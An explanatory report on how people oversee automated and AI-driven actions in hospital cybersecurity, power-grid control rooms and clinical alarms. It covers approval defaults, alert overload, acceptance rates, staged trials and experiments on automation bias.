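An approved action can fail. Microsoft also warns that an automated email investigation can fail after an analyst approves its actions, even though those actions may have succeeded. An analyst who sees only "failed" could wrongly assume that nothing has changed.

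Software can also carry out an action that no person approved. Microsoft's *The Action center* describes a system in which one tab lists actions awaiting a decision and another lists those already taken, with a column showing whether each was manual or automated. This distinction is becoming more important because Microsoft has been extending its email investigations to automatically approve all the pending actions they generate. The product calls this approval, but it is automatic mode, and a log that recorded only "approved" would not show that nobody had made a decision.

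Separate times also show where the delay comes from. In the invented record, ten minutes pass between detection and confirmed isolation. Six of those are the wait for the analyst, so faster software could save the hospital at most four minutes.

### What happens when nobody answers

If the analyst hasn't answered by 03:24, the software needs a default.

| Default | Risk the hospital accepts |
|---|---|
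| Do nothing | A real attack continues |
| Act | A mistaken isolation goes ahead although nobody has checked it |
| Pass the proposal to someone else | The attack continues during the handover, and the next person may know less about the ward |

Suppose operators don't answer 100 proposals to isolate a workstation, and the chance that the attack is real is 80% for each. If the system does nothing, about 80 real attacks continue. If it acts on every proposal, it isolates about 20 workstations needlessly. The better default depends on how much harm each of these outcomes would cause. Acting by default is automatic mode with a delay, so it needs the same limits as any other automatic action.

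Passing the proposal on can work well. If each of three people independently has a 70% chance of answering within five minutes, someone will answer within fifteen minutes about 97% of the time. But ransomware may also disable the hospital's phones or email, and then all three will miss the message. A hospital that escalates therefore still needs one of the other two defaults for when nobody responds.

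The default could also be a smaller action, such as blocking the workstation's outside connections while the software keeps asking about full isolation.

### Expiry, bulk approval and local knowledge

Proposals shouldn't stay open indefinitely. In Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*, pending actions expire after a week without approval. A week may be acceptable for removing an unwanted email, though somebody could open a malicious one in the meantime. It would be far too long for isolating the workstation, because the attack and the patients' needs can change within minutes. The hospital should log an expired proposal as expired rather than rejected, because a recorded rejection would suggest that an analyst had considered the evidence and disagreed.

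Long queues encourage people to approve proposals in bulk. Microsoft lets analysts select several pending actions of the same type, such as quarantining a file, and approve them together. This saves time when the actions are alike, but actions of the same type can have very different consequences. For example, isolating an intensive-care workstation could affect patients in a way that isolating a billing computer would not. Larger batches are also more likely to contain a mistake. Even if each proposal independently has a 95% chance of being right, a batch of 30 has about a 79% chance of containing at least one mistake.

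Joachim83 (2020), a user of Microsoft's support forum, reported that each suspected phishing message typically produced four proposals to delete emails and another to block each link. The software regularly mistook a shipping company's messages for phishing. The user wrote that somebody could very easily approve the proposals without a proper investigation, which deleted legitimate emails and blocked the links for the entire organisation. This is one person's account of an older version, but the mistake is easy to understand, because an analyst clearing a queue might not recognise a message that a colleague expecting a parcel would.

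Someone can have permission to approve an action without knowing what it will do. Microsoft Defender restricts approval to people with certain security roles, but these roles don't require experience on the ward that the action affects. Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains how administrators can upload their own guidelines to improve the recommendations. A hospital could use this to tell every analyst to ring the nurse in charge before isolating a clinical workstation, but an analyst in another city couldn't learn from the guidelines alone that the nurses are in the middle of a resuscitation.

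### Guided response for security analysts

Microsoft's guided response is one of the few widely deployed recommendation systems with published test results. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the version that Microsoft launched in April 2024. Every 15 minutes, the system processed new alerts and classified each incident as a real attack, a false alarm or harmless activity. It could also recommend containing an account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine.

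The software showed a recommendation only if it met a 90% precision threshold, meaning that about nine in ten recommendations should be correct. Freitas and Gharib thought that acting without approval would require about 99%, which is often impractical. Requiring approval let Microsoft use less certain recommendations, but it relied on analysts to catch the additional mistakes. Even with the lower threshold, the software classified only 41% of incidents.

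In tests on past data, the model that recommended actions reached 99% precision. The data contained only alerts where analysts had taken one of the three actions, although in practice they take no action on most alerts. The test therefore measured how often the model chose the same action as the analysts, and couldn't show whether they should have acted at all.

In one region's test, the model labelled 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as false alarms or harmless. An analyst who accepted one of these labels would have closed the case on a real attack. Freitas and Gharib call this mistake rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is its share of all 9,160 incidents, most of which were not real attacks.

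The products have since taken over much more of the work. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of Perception, a group of AI agents for security teams. One agent can now reach a verdict, right or wrong, on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Another investigates confirmed threats and recommends a response, such as isolating a device, while people approve critical actions. Microsoft also reports that an agent for sorting phishing alerts saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed.

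Microsoft no longer asks for approval of every protective measure. *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduced a preview of vulnerability shielding, which is on by default and applies temporary protection to systems with known flaws. During an attack it acts without approval, and Microsoft designed it to choose the narrowest protection that works. Microsoft still advises having a qualified analyst review every recommendation from Defender's AI assistant before anyone acts on it. It also warns that a response can take several minutes to generate, which leaves the analyst less time.

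### Assistants in electricity control rooms

Grid operators have more time for some of their decisions. When a power line is likely to be overloaded, they can reroute electricity by changing switches in substations. Switching costs almost nothing, but there are far too many combinations of switch settings for a person to compare.

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to give operators several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that simple switching could reduce line congestion by 10–20%.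 At the time, it covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything except planning the next day.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a newer tool from Elia Group that suggests switching actions to grid planners. Planners take about 45 minutes to choose these actions in Germany and aim for under 30 in Belgium, so the tool has to deliver its results within 15 minutes to leave time for review. It searches tens of thousands of arrangements a second with a simplified model of the grid, then tests the most promising ones with a fuller model. Planners at two European grid companies are evaluating it.

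The tool doesn't calculate short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, which is whether the grid settles after a disturbance. Westerbeck and colleagues leave these checks to the operators. This division is sensible only if operators know which checks are missing and have time to do them. In Belgium, if a result arrives after 15 minutes, operators have less than 15 minutes left for these checks.

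Computing time is less of a problem on small test grids. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) took less than a second to produce suggestions and check that the grid could survive the loss of any one component. After the operator chooses a suggestion, the assistant applies it and displays the resulting state of the grid, so the operator can see whether it worked.

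Adoption is still limited. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 grid companies, with savings of up to $100 million. But it concluded that they were still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and that none could handle every major technical limit automatically and accurately at scale.

Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets an AI tool choose and activate reserve power automatically to balance supply and demand, and its operators regularly check the results. These small, frequent adjustments suit automatic mode better than switching does, because switching can leave the grid with fewer alternative routes if a line fails.

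### Agents that ask for help

RTE, the French grid company, and its partners have tested a different arrangement, in which an AI agent runs a simulated grid by itself and warns the operator if it predicts that it will fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with 100 participants based on this idea. An "attention budget" limited how often each agent could raise an alarm. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, which would give an operator time to study the problem.

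The best agent avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. It gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts. Its last warnings before the other three came about ten minutes ahead, too late for an operator relying on them to prepare.

More capable agents can be harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues tested an alarm rule that simulated the loss of further power lines. The rule gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never took any action, but in only 13 when paired with an agent that could correct many problems. The passive agent failed for simple reasons that the rule could detect. The more capable agent solved many of the simple problems, so its remaining failures were more complicated.

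No human operators took part in the contest, and the attention budget is only a rough model of how people work. The European project AI4REALNET, which runs until March 2027, is developing ways to test such assistants with people. Its grid assistant, AINETUS, offers suggestions that operators can adopt and has a component that predicts when an AI agent will fail (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). The partners planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April 2026. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a CORDIS progress report up to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios but gives no results from trials with operators.

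Results from simulation may not carry over to physical systems. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), software that predicted when a medical robot would fail to steer a wire through blood vessels detected at least 99.3% of failures in simulation. In a physical model, the predicted risk still rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs, often past the 50% warning threshold. A grid operator or analyst who received such warnings could soon learn to ignore them.

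### What an acceptance rate can show

Vendors often measure recommendations by acceptance rate, the share that operators approve. The override rate is the share they reject or change. Freitas and Gharib report that 89% of user feedback on guided response was positive, based on whether users confirmed or dismissed a recommendation. This figure doesn't measure how many of the confirmed recommendations were right.

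Suppose three hospitals each receive 400 recommendations a year and approve 380 (95%) of them. The analyst at hospital A checks every recommendation and makes no mistakes. The analysts at hospitals B and C approve 95% of recommendations without reading them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 380 | 380 | 280 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 120 |
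| Wrong ones approved | 0 | 19 | 114 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Right ones rejected | 0 | 19 | 14 |

Hospitals A and B have equally good software, but only A's analyst prevents many mistakes. Hospital C carries out 114 wrong actions with the same acceptance rate.

An independent expert could distinguish the hospitals by first reviewing the 20 rejections at each. All 20 were justified at hospital A, but only one was at B and six were at C. The expert would also need to check approvals, though small samples can mislead. If the expert examined 20 of hospital B's 380 approvals, they would have about a 35% chance of finding no mistakes.

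The acceptance rate is more useful if the hospital also knows how often the software is right. At hospital C, 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and the analyst rejected only 5% of all recommendations. Even if every rejection was justified, at least 25% of the recommendations were wrong but approved, which amounts to at least 100 wrong actions. The hospital could calculate this minimum without reviewing individual approvals.

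Changes in the acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose hospital A's analyst always approves certain kinds of action, such as blocking addresses nobody uses, which make up 300 of the 400 proposals. The hospital pre-authorises those actions, so the analyst now sees only the other 100 proposals and approves 80 of them. The acceptance rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, although the software and the analyst are as good as before.

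## Alert-only mode and the burden of alarms

Plants and hospitals usually start with alert-only mode because the software can't stop a pump or cut off a workstation by itself, so a wrong detection normally wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. CISA and its co-authors urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, which has no permanent connection back in. An intruder who takes over such a system can send false alerts but can't use it to reach a controller. The HSE's antivirus software was in alert-only mode because of a setting, which is a weaker guarantee because an administrator can change it.

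A false alert can still stop a process if an operator believes it. An operator who reads that a turbine bearing is failing may shut the turbine down. CISA lists unnecessary downtime among the risks of false alarms from AI.

The bigger risk is that a true alert leads to no effective action. PwC's review of the Irish attack describes several warnings in the four days before the encryption. On 10 May 2021 one hospital asked its security supplier about alerts for Cobalt Strike. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. On 12 May a second hospital warned the HSE about suspicious activity. The HSE traced it to two of its own servers, then wrongly concluded that it had started at the hospital. On 13 May the HSE's supplier emailed to say that at least 16 systems had unhandled threats going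 back to 7 May, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran at about one o'clock the next morning.

People read these warnings but misjudged them or took steps that left the intruder in place. In response to an alert on 13 May, the Department of Health had specialists equip most of its machines with software that automatically blocked the ransomware when it ran.

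### Why most alerts are false

Suppose monitoring software examines 100,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to real attacks. It detects 99% of the real ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (0.0001), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.01). The software raises about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the hospital needs 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

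Better detection hardly helps. Even if the software caught every attack, about 1 alert in 100 would still be real. Fewer false alarms help much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Ten real events a day is also a generous assumption for one hospital. With one real event a month, the first row would have about 30,000 false alerts for each true one.

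A vendor's "99%" can therefore mean different things. Microsoft's 99% for containment is precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The 99% for the software in this example is its detection rate, and its precision is only 1%. For this reason, CISA and its co-authors tell operators to compare the false alarms they expect with the base rate of true ones.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

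Process engineers have worked on this problem for decades and have agreed on limits. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles the documents' benchmarks for large plants with central control rooms.

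| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every 10 minutes | More than 2 every 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Too many high |

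The limit of one alarm every ten minutes reflects how long an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in the same period.

Many plants have far exceeded these limits. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA target of 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the target for normal running. Both sets of figures are old, and plants may have improved since. The averages also understate the difficulty, because operators most need alarms when something has gone wrong. The Energy Institute's peak rates were 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes,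 against a target of 10.

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For about five hours, operators tried to keep the plant running while liquid filled a vessel whose outlet valve was shut but appeared open on the control system. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which injured 26 people, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Even divided between them, that was more than ten times the rate that counts as an alarm flood. The alarms that could have led them to the vessel were among hundreds of others.

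The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated the explosion, asks in its guidance *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Many AI alerts, such as "Unusual traffic at controller 7", would fail this test because a control-room operator can't tell from them what to do. The regulator's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets stricter requirements for "highly managed alarms", which are those a plant relies on to prevent a major accident. A plant that relies on someone answering an AI alert to prevent such an accident should hold that alert to the same standard.

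### Monitor alarms and medication alerts

Intensive-care staff hear many more alarms than control-room operators are supposed to. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan neonatal unit, recorded 565,413 alarms. The median per newborn was 9,993, and the worst hour had 201. Of all the alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The median audible alarm lasted 8 seconds, so it may have stopped before a nurse could reach the cot.

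Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if somebody is expected to intervene within a set time to stop the patient getting worse. Fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet this definition, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025). *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in recent reviews. A non-actionable alarm can still be accurate. For example, a baby's oxygen level may dip and then recover without help, so a more accurate sensor wouldn't prevent that alarm.

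Staff who hear thousands of such alarms may respond late or not at all, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* recounts that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, linked poor alarm management to patient deaths and made alarm safety a national goal for 2014.

Ordering software also alerts doctors when they prescribe a drug that may be unsafe. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and about 3 of every 100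 appropriate ones. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would miss the minority of overrides that were dangerous.

### Alerts that security analysts never open

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to deal with them, and investigated 37%. If all seven worked the same eight-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated, which is enough to recognise a familiar false alarm but hardly enough to phone a hospital ward.

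*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Averages can overstate the typical load, however. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the mean was close to 1,000 alerts a day but the median was only about 100, because a few very large organisations raise the mean. At that survey's median of 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, 100 alerts still take 75 hours, which would fill the working day of more than nine analysts. Companies that sell AI for handling alerts sponsored or published these sources, so they had an interest in reporting heavy workloads.

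The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were the main operational burden for security teams. While 66% of organisations had automated some responses, the share with fully automated responses fell from 16% to 13% in a year, which Lemon attributes partly to caution about false positives. The share that said they could typically contain a confirmed threat within seconds also fell, from 8% to 3%, and 38% needed hours.

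A more basic problem for industrial plants is that alerts may not reach anyone prepared to handle them. SANS (2026) surveyed 444 security staff and found that only 45% of security operations centres fully or partly monitored equipment such as operational technology (OT). A water company could install an excellent detector on its pump controllers but send the alerts to a security team that doesn't monitor pumps, or to control-room staff with no training in intrusions.

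### Filtering alerts and what the filter hides

The usual remedies shorten the list of alarms, but each also creates a new way for operators to make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

*Grouping* combines related alerts into one incident. At the HSE, it could have shown the threats on 16 systems as one spreading attack. But if the software groups an alert about a real password theft with forty alerts triggered by a maintenance script, an analyst may close all of them as maintenance.

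*Prioritising* puts the most serious alerts first. When a team reads only 37% of its alerts, a low-priority alert may go unread. The Irish hospital with the Cobalt Strike alerts took no further action after its supplier called the risk low.

Delaying an alarm until the condition has lasted for some time removes brief alarms. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have removed up to 87% of the alarms, leaving about 72,000, each of which would have sounded 30 seconds later. Some alarms may have been brief because a nurse responded quickly, so their length doesn't prove that they were unnecessary.

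*Suppression* stops an alarm from appearing at all. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm to hide it temporarily. IChemE's definition of shelving includes a control, such as a time limit, that brings the alarm back. Without one, an operator may shelve a faulty sensor's alarm on Monday, and the operators on shift on Thursday may not know that the alarm is still hidden after the sensor has been repaired.

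The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the load. It also describes an easy way to test any proposed change, by taking the past month's or year's alarms and working out what operators would have seen with the change in place. A hospital can test a security filter the same way, provided it checks which real incidents the filter would have hidden as well as how much it would have shortened the list.

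AI can filter more selectively. Suppose an AI filter removes 95% of the 1,000 false alerts in the earlier example and mistakenly removes 5% of the 10 real ones. Analysts now receive about 60 alerts a day, of which roughly one in six is real. If they could previously read only 300 of the 1,010 alerts, picked at random, they would have seen about three real ones a day and missed about seven. With the filter, they see more than nine a day and miss about one every two days.

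Each mistake the filter makes is more dangerous, though, because the filter may remove the same kind of attack every time, and an intruder who discovers this can keep using that kind of attack. The losses may also be well above 5%. In one test, Microsoft's guided response mislabelled 19% of real attacks. Analysts could check a sample of the discarded alerts, but in this example, checking 20 a day would turn up a real one only about once every three months. Staging test attacks would reveal a blind spot faster, if the testers think of the right attack.

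An organisation can't check how alerts are being filtered if it doesn't know that an analyst is asking a chatbot which ones matter. In the SANS survey, 79% of teams used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* quotes the survey report's finding that analysts often adopt such tools individually, with little organised validation.

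Some designers instead limit the number of alerts from the start. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes AI that looks for disagreement between a patient's notes and vital signs, with an alert budget that clinicians agree on before training. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and if one in five is useful, about five of the six are not. A unit that will accept only two alerts a day, with at least one in three useful, needs an alert rate of at most 1.7%. A budget protects nurses' attention, but the hospital has to ask separately how many deteriorating patients the model will miss at that rate.

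### Running a trial before giving the system more authority

Alert-only mode also lets an organisation test a system before allowing it to act. CISA and its co-authors recommend testing AI on separate equipment before moving it into a working plant for further tests. In the plant, the software can record what it would have done, and staff can compare this with what operators did.

For the intensive-care workstations, each case falls into one of four groups:

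| | Analyst isolated the machine | Analyst left it connected |
|---|---|---|
| Software would have isolated it | Agreement, though both may be wrong | A false alarm, or an attack the analyst missed |
| Software would have left it connected | An attack the software missed, or a needless isolation | Agreement, though both may have missed an attack |

An independent reviewer has to investigate the cases where the software and the analysts disagreed, because an analyst's decision doesn't prove what happened. Suppose the software would have isolated 40 workstations in six months. Analysts isolated 12 of them, all with real infections, and a later review finds infections on three of the other 28. Automatic mode would have stopped three attacks that the analysts missed and needlessly cut off 25 machines. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the 25 machines were.

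If analysts read the software's proposed action before deciding, some of their agreement with it is only compliance. Hiding the alerts completely keeps their judgement independent, but the hospital may then fail to act on a warning of a real attack. A reasonable compromise is to show the alert and hide the proposed action until the analyst has decided.

The trial should count alerts as staff experience them. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) divides each patient's stay into eight-hour blocks and counts at most one alarm per block. It compares its model, iCARS, with other warning scores at the same number of alarms per occupied bed per day, so that no model looks better merely because it raises more alarms. But if the installed system repeats its warning every ten minutes, nurses could hear 48 alarms in a block where the paper's method would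 count one.

A hospital could then decide on promotion separately for each action and type of machine. The following criteria are suggestions:

| Promotion | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| From alert-only to recommendation mode | On review, most of the proposed actions were right and came early enough to help, and there were few enough for the analysts on each shift to check |
| To automatic mode | In several hundred cases, wrong actions were rare enough for the ward to accept; the software was faster than analysts by a margin that mattered; it caught staged attacks; and staff successfully reversed the action on real equipment |

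The hospital should write down the criteria before the trial, or it will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets. It also needs a rule for when to return the system to alert-only mode. CISA and its co-authors want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems if performance or safety drops. A major update to the model is another good reason to go back to alert-only mode for a while.

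### Why rare events make the record weak

As with missed attacks, it takes about 300 cases without a mistake to show that fewer than 1% of isolations would be wrong. Software that proposes isolating an intensive-care workstation once a month would need 25 years to produce that many cases.

Evidence about missed events builds up even more slowly, because it depends on real events. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* (2025) followed 1,529 patients on ordinary wards and recorded more than 10 million minutes of vital signs. Only 68 patients died, needed emergency surgery or went to intensive care, and 56 of those had data good enough for closer analysis. If a system had warned of 50 of those 56 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 95%.

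Serious cyberattacks are much rarer than that. If a hospital can expect one every five years, a one-year trial has about an 82% chance of including none. In such a year, software that could never detect an attack would miss none, just as perfect software would.

Hospitals can pool their records, replay past attacks or stage new ones. Pooling gives more cases, but wards and networks differ between hospitals. Replays contain only what the old sensors recorded, and staged attacks reflect what the testers know how to do. None of these methods shows how an intruder would react if the software took action, because in alert-only mode it only notifies operators.

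A trial therefore gives a much better measure of how often the software would disrupt normal work than of how many attacks it would stop. That may be enough to justify letting the software block an address nobody uses, since a missed attack leaves the hospital no worse off than before, but it does not justify reducing night staff on the assumption that the software will catch the next attack.

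## Why operators approve wrong recommendations

An analyst who follows wrong automated advice makes a *commission error*. For example, the security software flags a maintenance script as ransomware, and the analyst approves isolating the intensive-care workstation without calling the ward. If the software raises no alert during a real attack and the analyst misses signs visible in the network records, that is an *omission error*.

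*Automation bias* can cause both. People with this bias rely too much on the software and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, discount information that contradicts it. *Complacency* is a related problem, in which people monitor an automated system less than they should because it usually works. An analyst who never checks the pump network because the software monitors it is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. The analyst shows automation bias when they have to make a decision and accept the software's answer instead of checking the network themselves.

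Complacency and automation bias overlap, since an analyst who has stopped looking will also miss whatever the software misses. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together as problems of attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and practice alone didn't overcome the problem.

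### Measuring automation bias

A wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because the operator might have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers therefore compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't. Others ask each person for a judgement before and after the advice, then count how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Medical researchers call such a switch an accepted negative consultation.

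The measured rate at which operators switch to wrong recommendations depends heavily on which cases a study divides by. Suppose an analyst judges 200 incidents alone and then sees the software's recommendation for each. The software is wrong about 40 of them. The analyst had judged 30 of those correctly, but changes six answers to match the software. The analyst also approves the other 10 wrong recommendations, having already made the same mistake alone. The six changed answers are 3% of all incidents, 15% of the wrong recommendations, and 20% of the wrong recommendations where the analyst had first been right.

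| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed to wrong, among all judgements | 6 / 200 | 3% |
| Right answers changed to wrong, among right answers that met wrong advice | 6 / 30 | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 16 / 40 | 40% |

The 3% looks reassuring mainly because the software is usually right. The 20% is the best measure of the software's influence on the analyst. A gating rule should use the 40%, which is *a* in the earlier formula, even though the software didn't cause all of those mistakes.

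When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight an analyst gives to advice ranges from 0, which means ignoring it, to 1, which means adopting it completely. If an analyst first puts the chance of an attack at 20%, the software estimates 80%, and the analyst settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so moving halfway isn't a bias in itself. It is a problem if people give the same weight to advice they could have recognised as poor.

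### The flight-simulation experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do.

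Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six.

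Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid itself scored 88. A hospital that installs a recommendation system could similarly see its analysts' overall accuracy rise, even though they make some mistakes they would not have made alone.

Skitka then studied why people follow wrong instructions. They might fail to check the other instruments, or they might check them and believe the computer anyway. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose which engine to shut down, knowing how reliable each source was. On average they showed no preference for the computer and generally went with the more reliable source. In a scenario about a car, 69 other students also showed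 no overall preference.

Skitka concluded that commission errors come mostly from not checking. This is plausible, but the students in the scenarios had no joystick to operate, and the researchers gave them both readings with exact reliability figures. The scenarios show that people can weigh the evidence sensibly when it is presented to them, but some students in the simulator may have glanced at the right gauge and trusted the aid anyway.

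Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An analyst who wrongly isolated a workstation could therefore honestly report having seen evidence of an attack, so investigators would need a record of what was on the screen.

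### Pathologists, cadets and online workers

In a 2012 systematic review of the clinical evidence, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered studies that reported negative consultations at rates of 6% to 11%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compare their own result from pathology with this range in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software raises the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

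In the pathology experiment, 28 trained staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

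Like the 3% in the analyst example, the 7% is a share of all judgements, and the 560 here include those where the AI was right. The rate among experts who had been right and then received wrong advice must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice, which could have moved some experts from right to wrong, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without help.

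The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But when experts followed the AI and their estimates crossed the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. An aid can therefore improve estimates on average and still make the decisions that depend on a threshold worse. A hospital that isolates machines above a certain probability of attack should test how the aid affects isolation decisions as well as probability estimates.

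*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Usually, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the person could switch to it. The main analysis covers trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. The nine-country group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

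Here too, the totals include trials with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training caused it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, though the gap remained after adjustment for practice scores.

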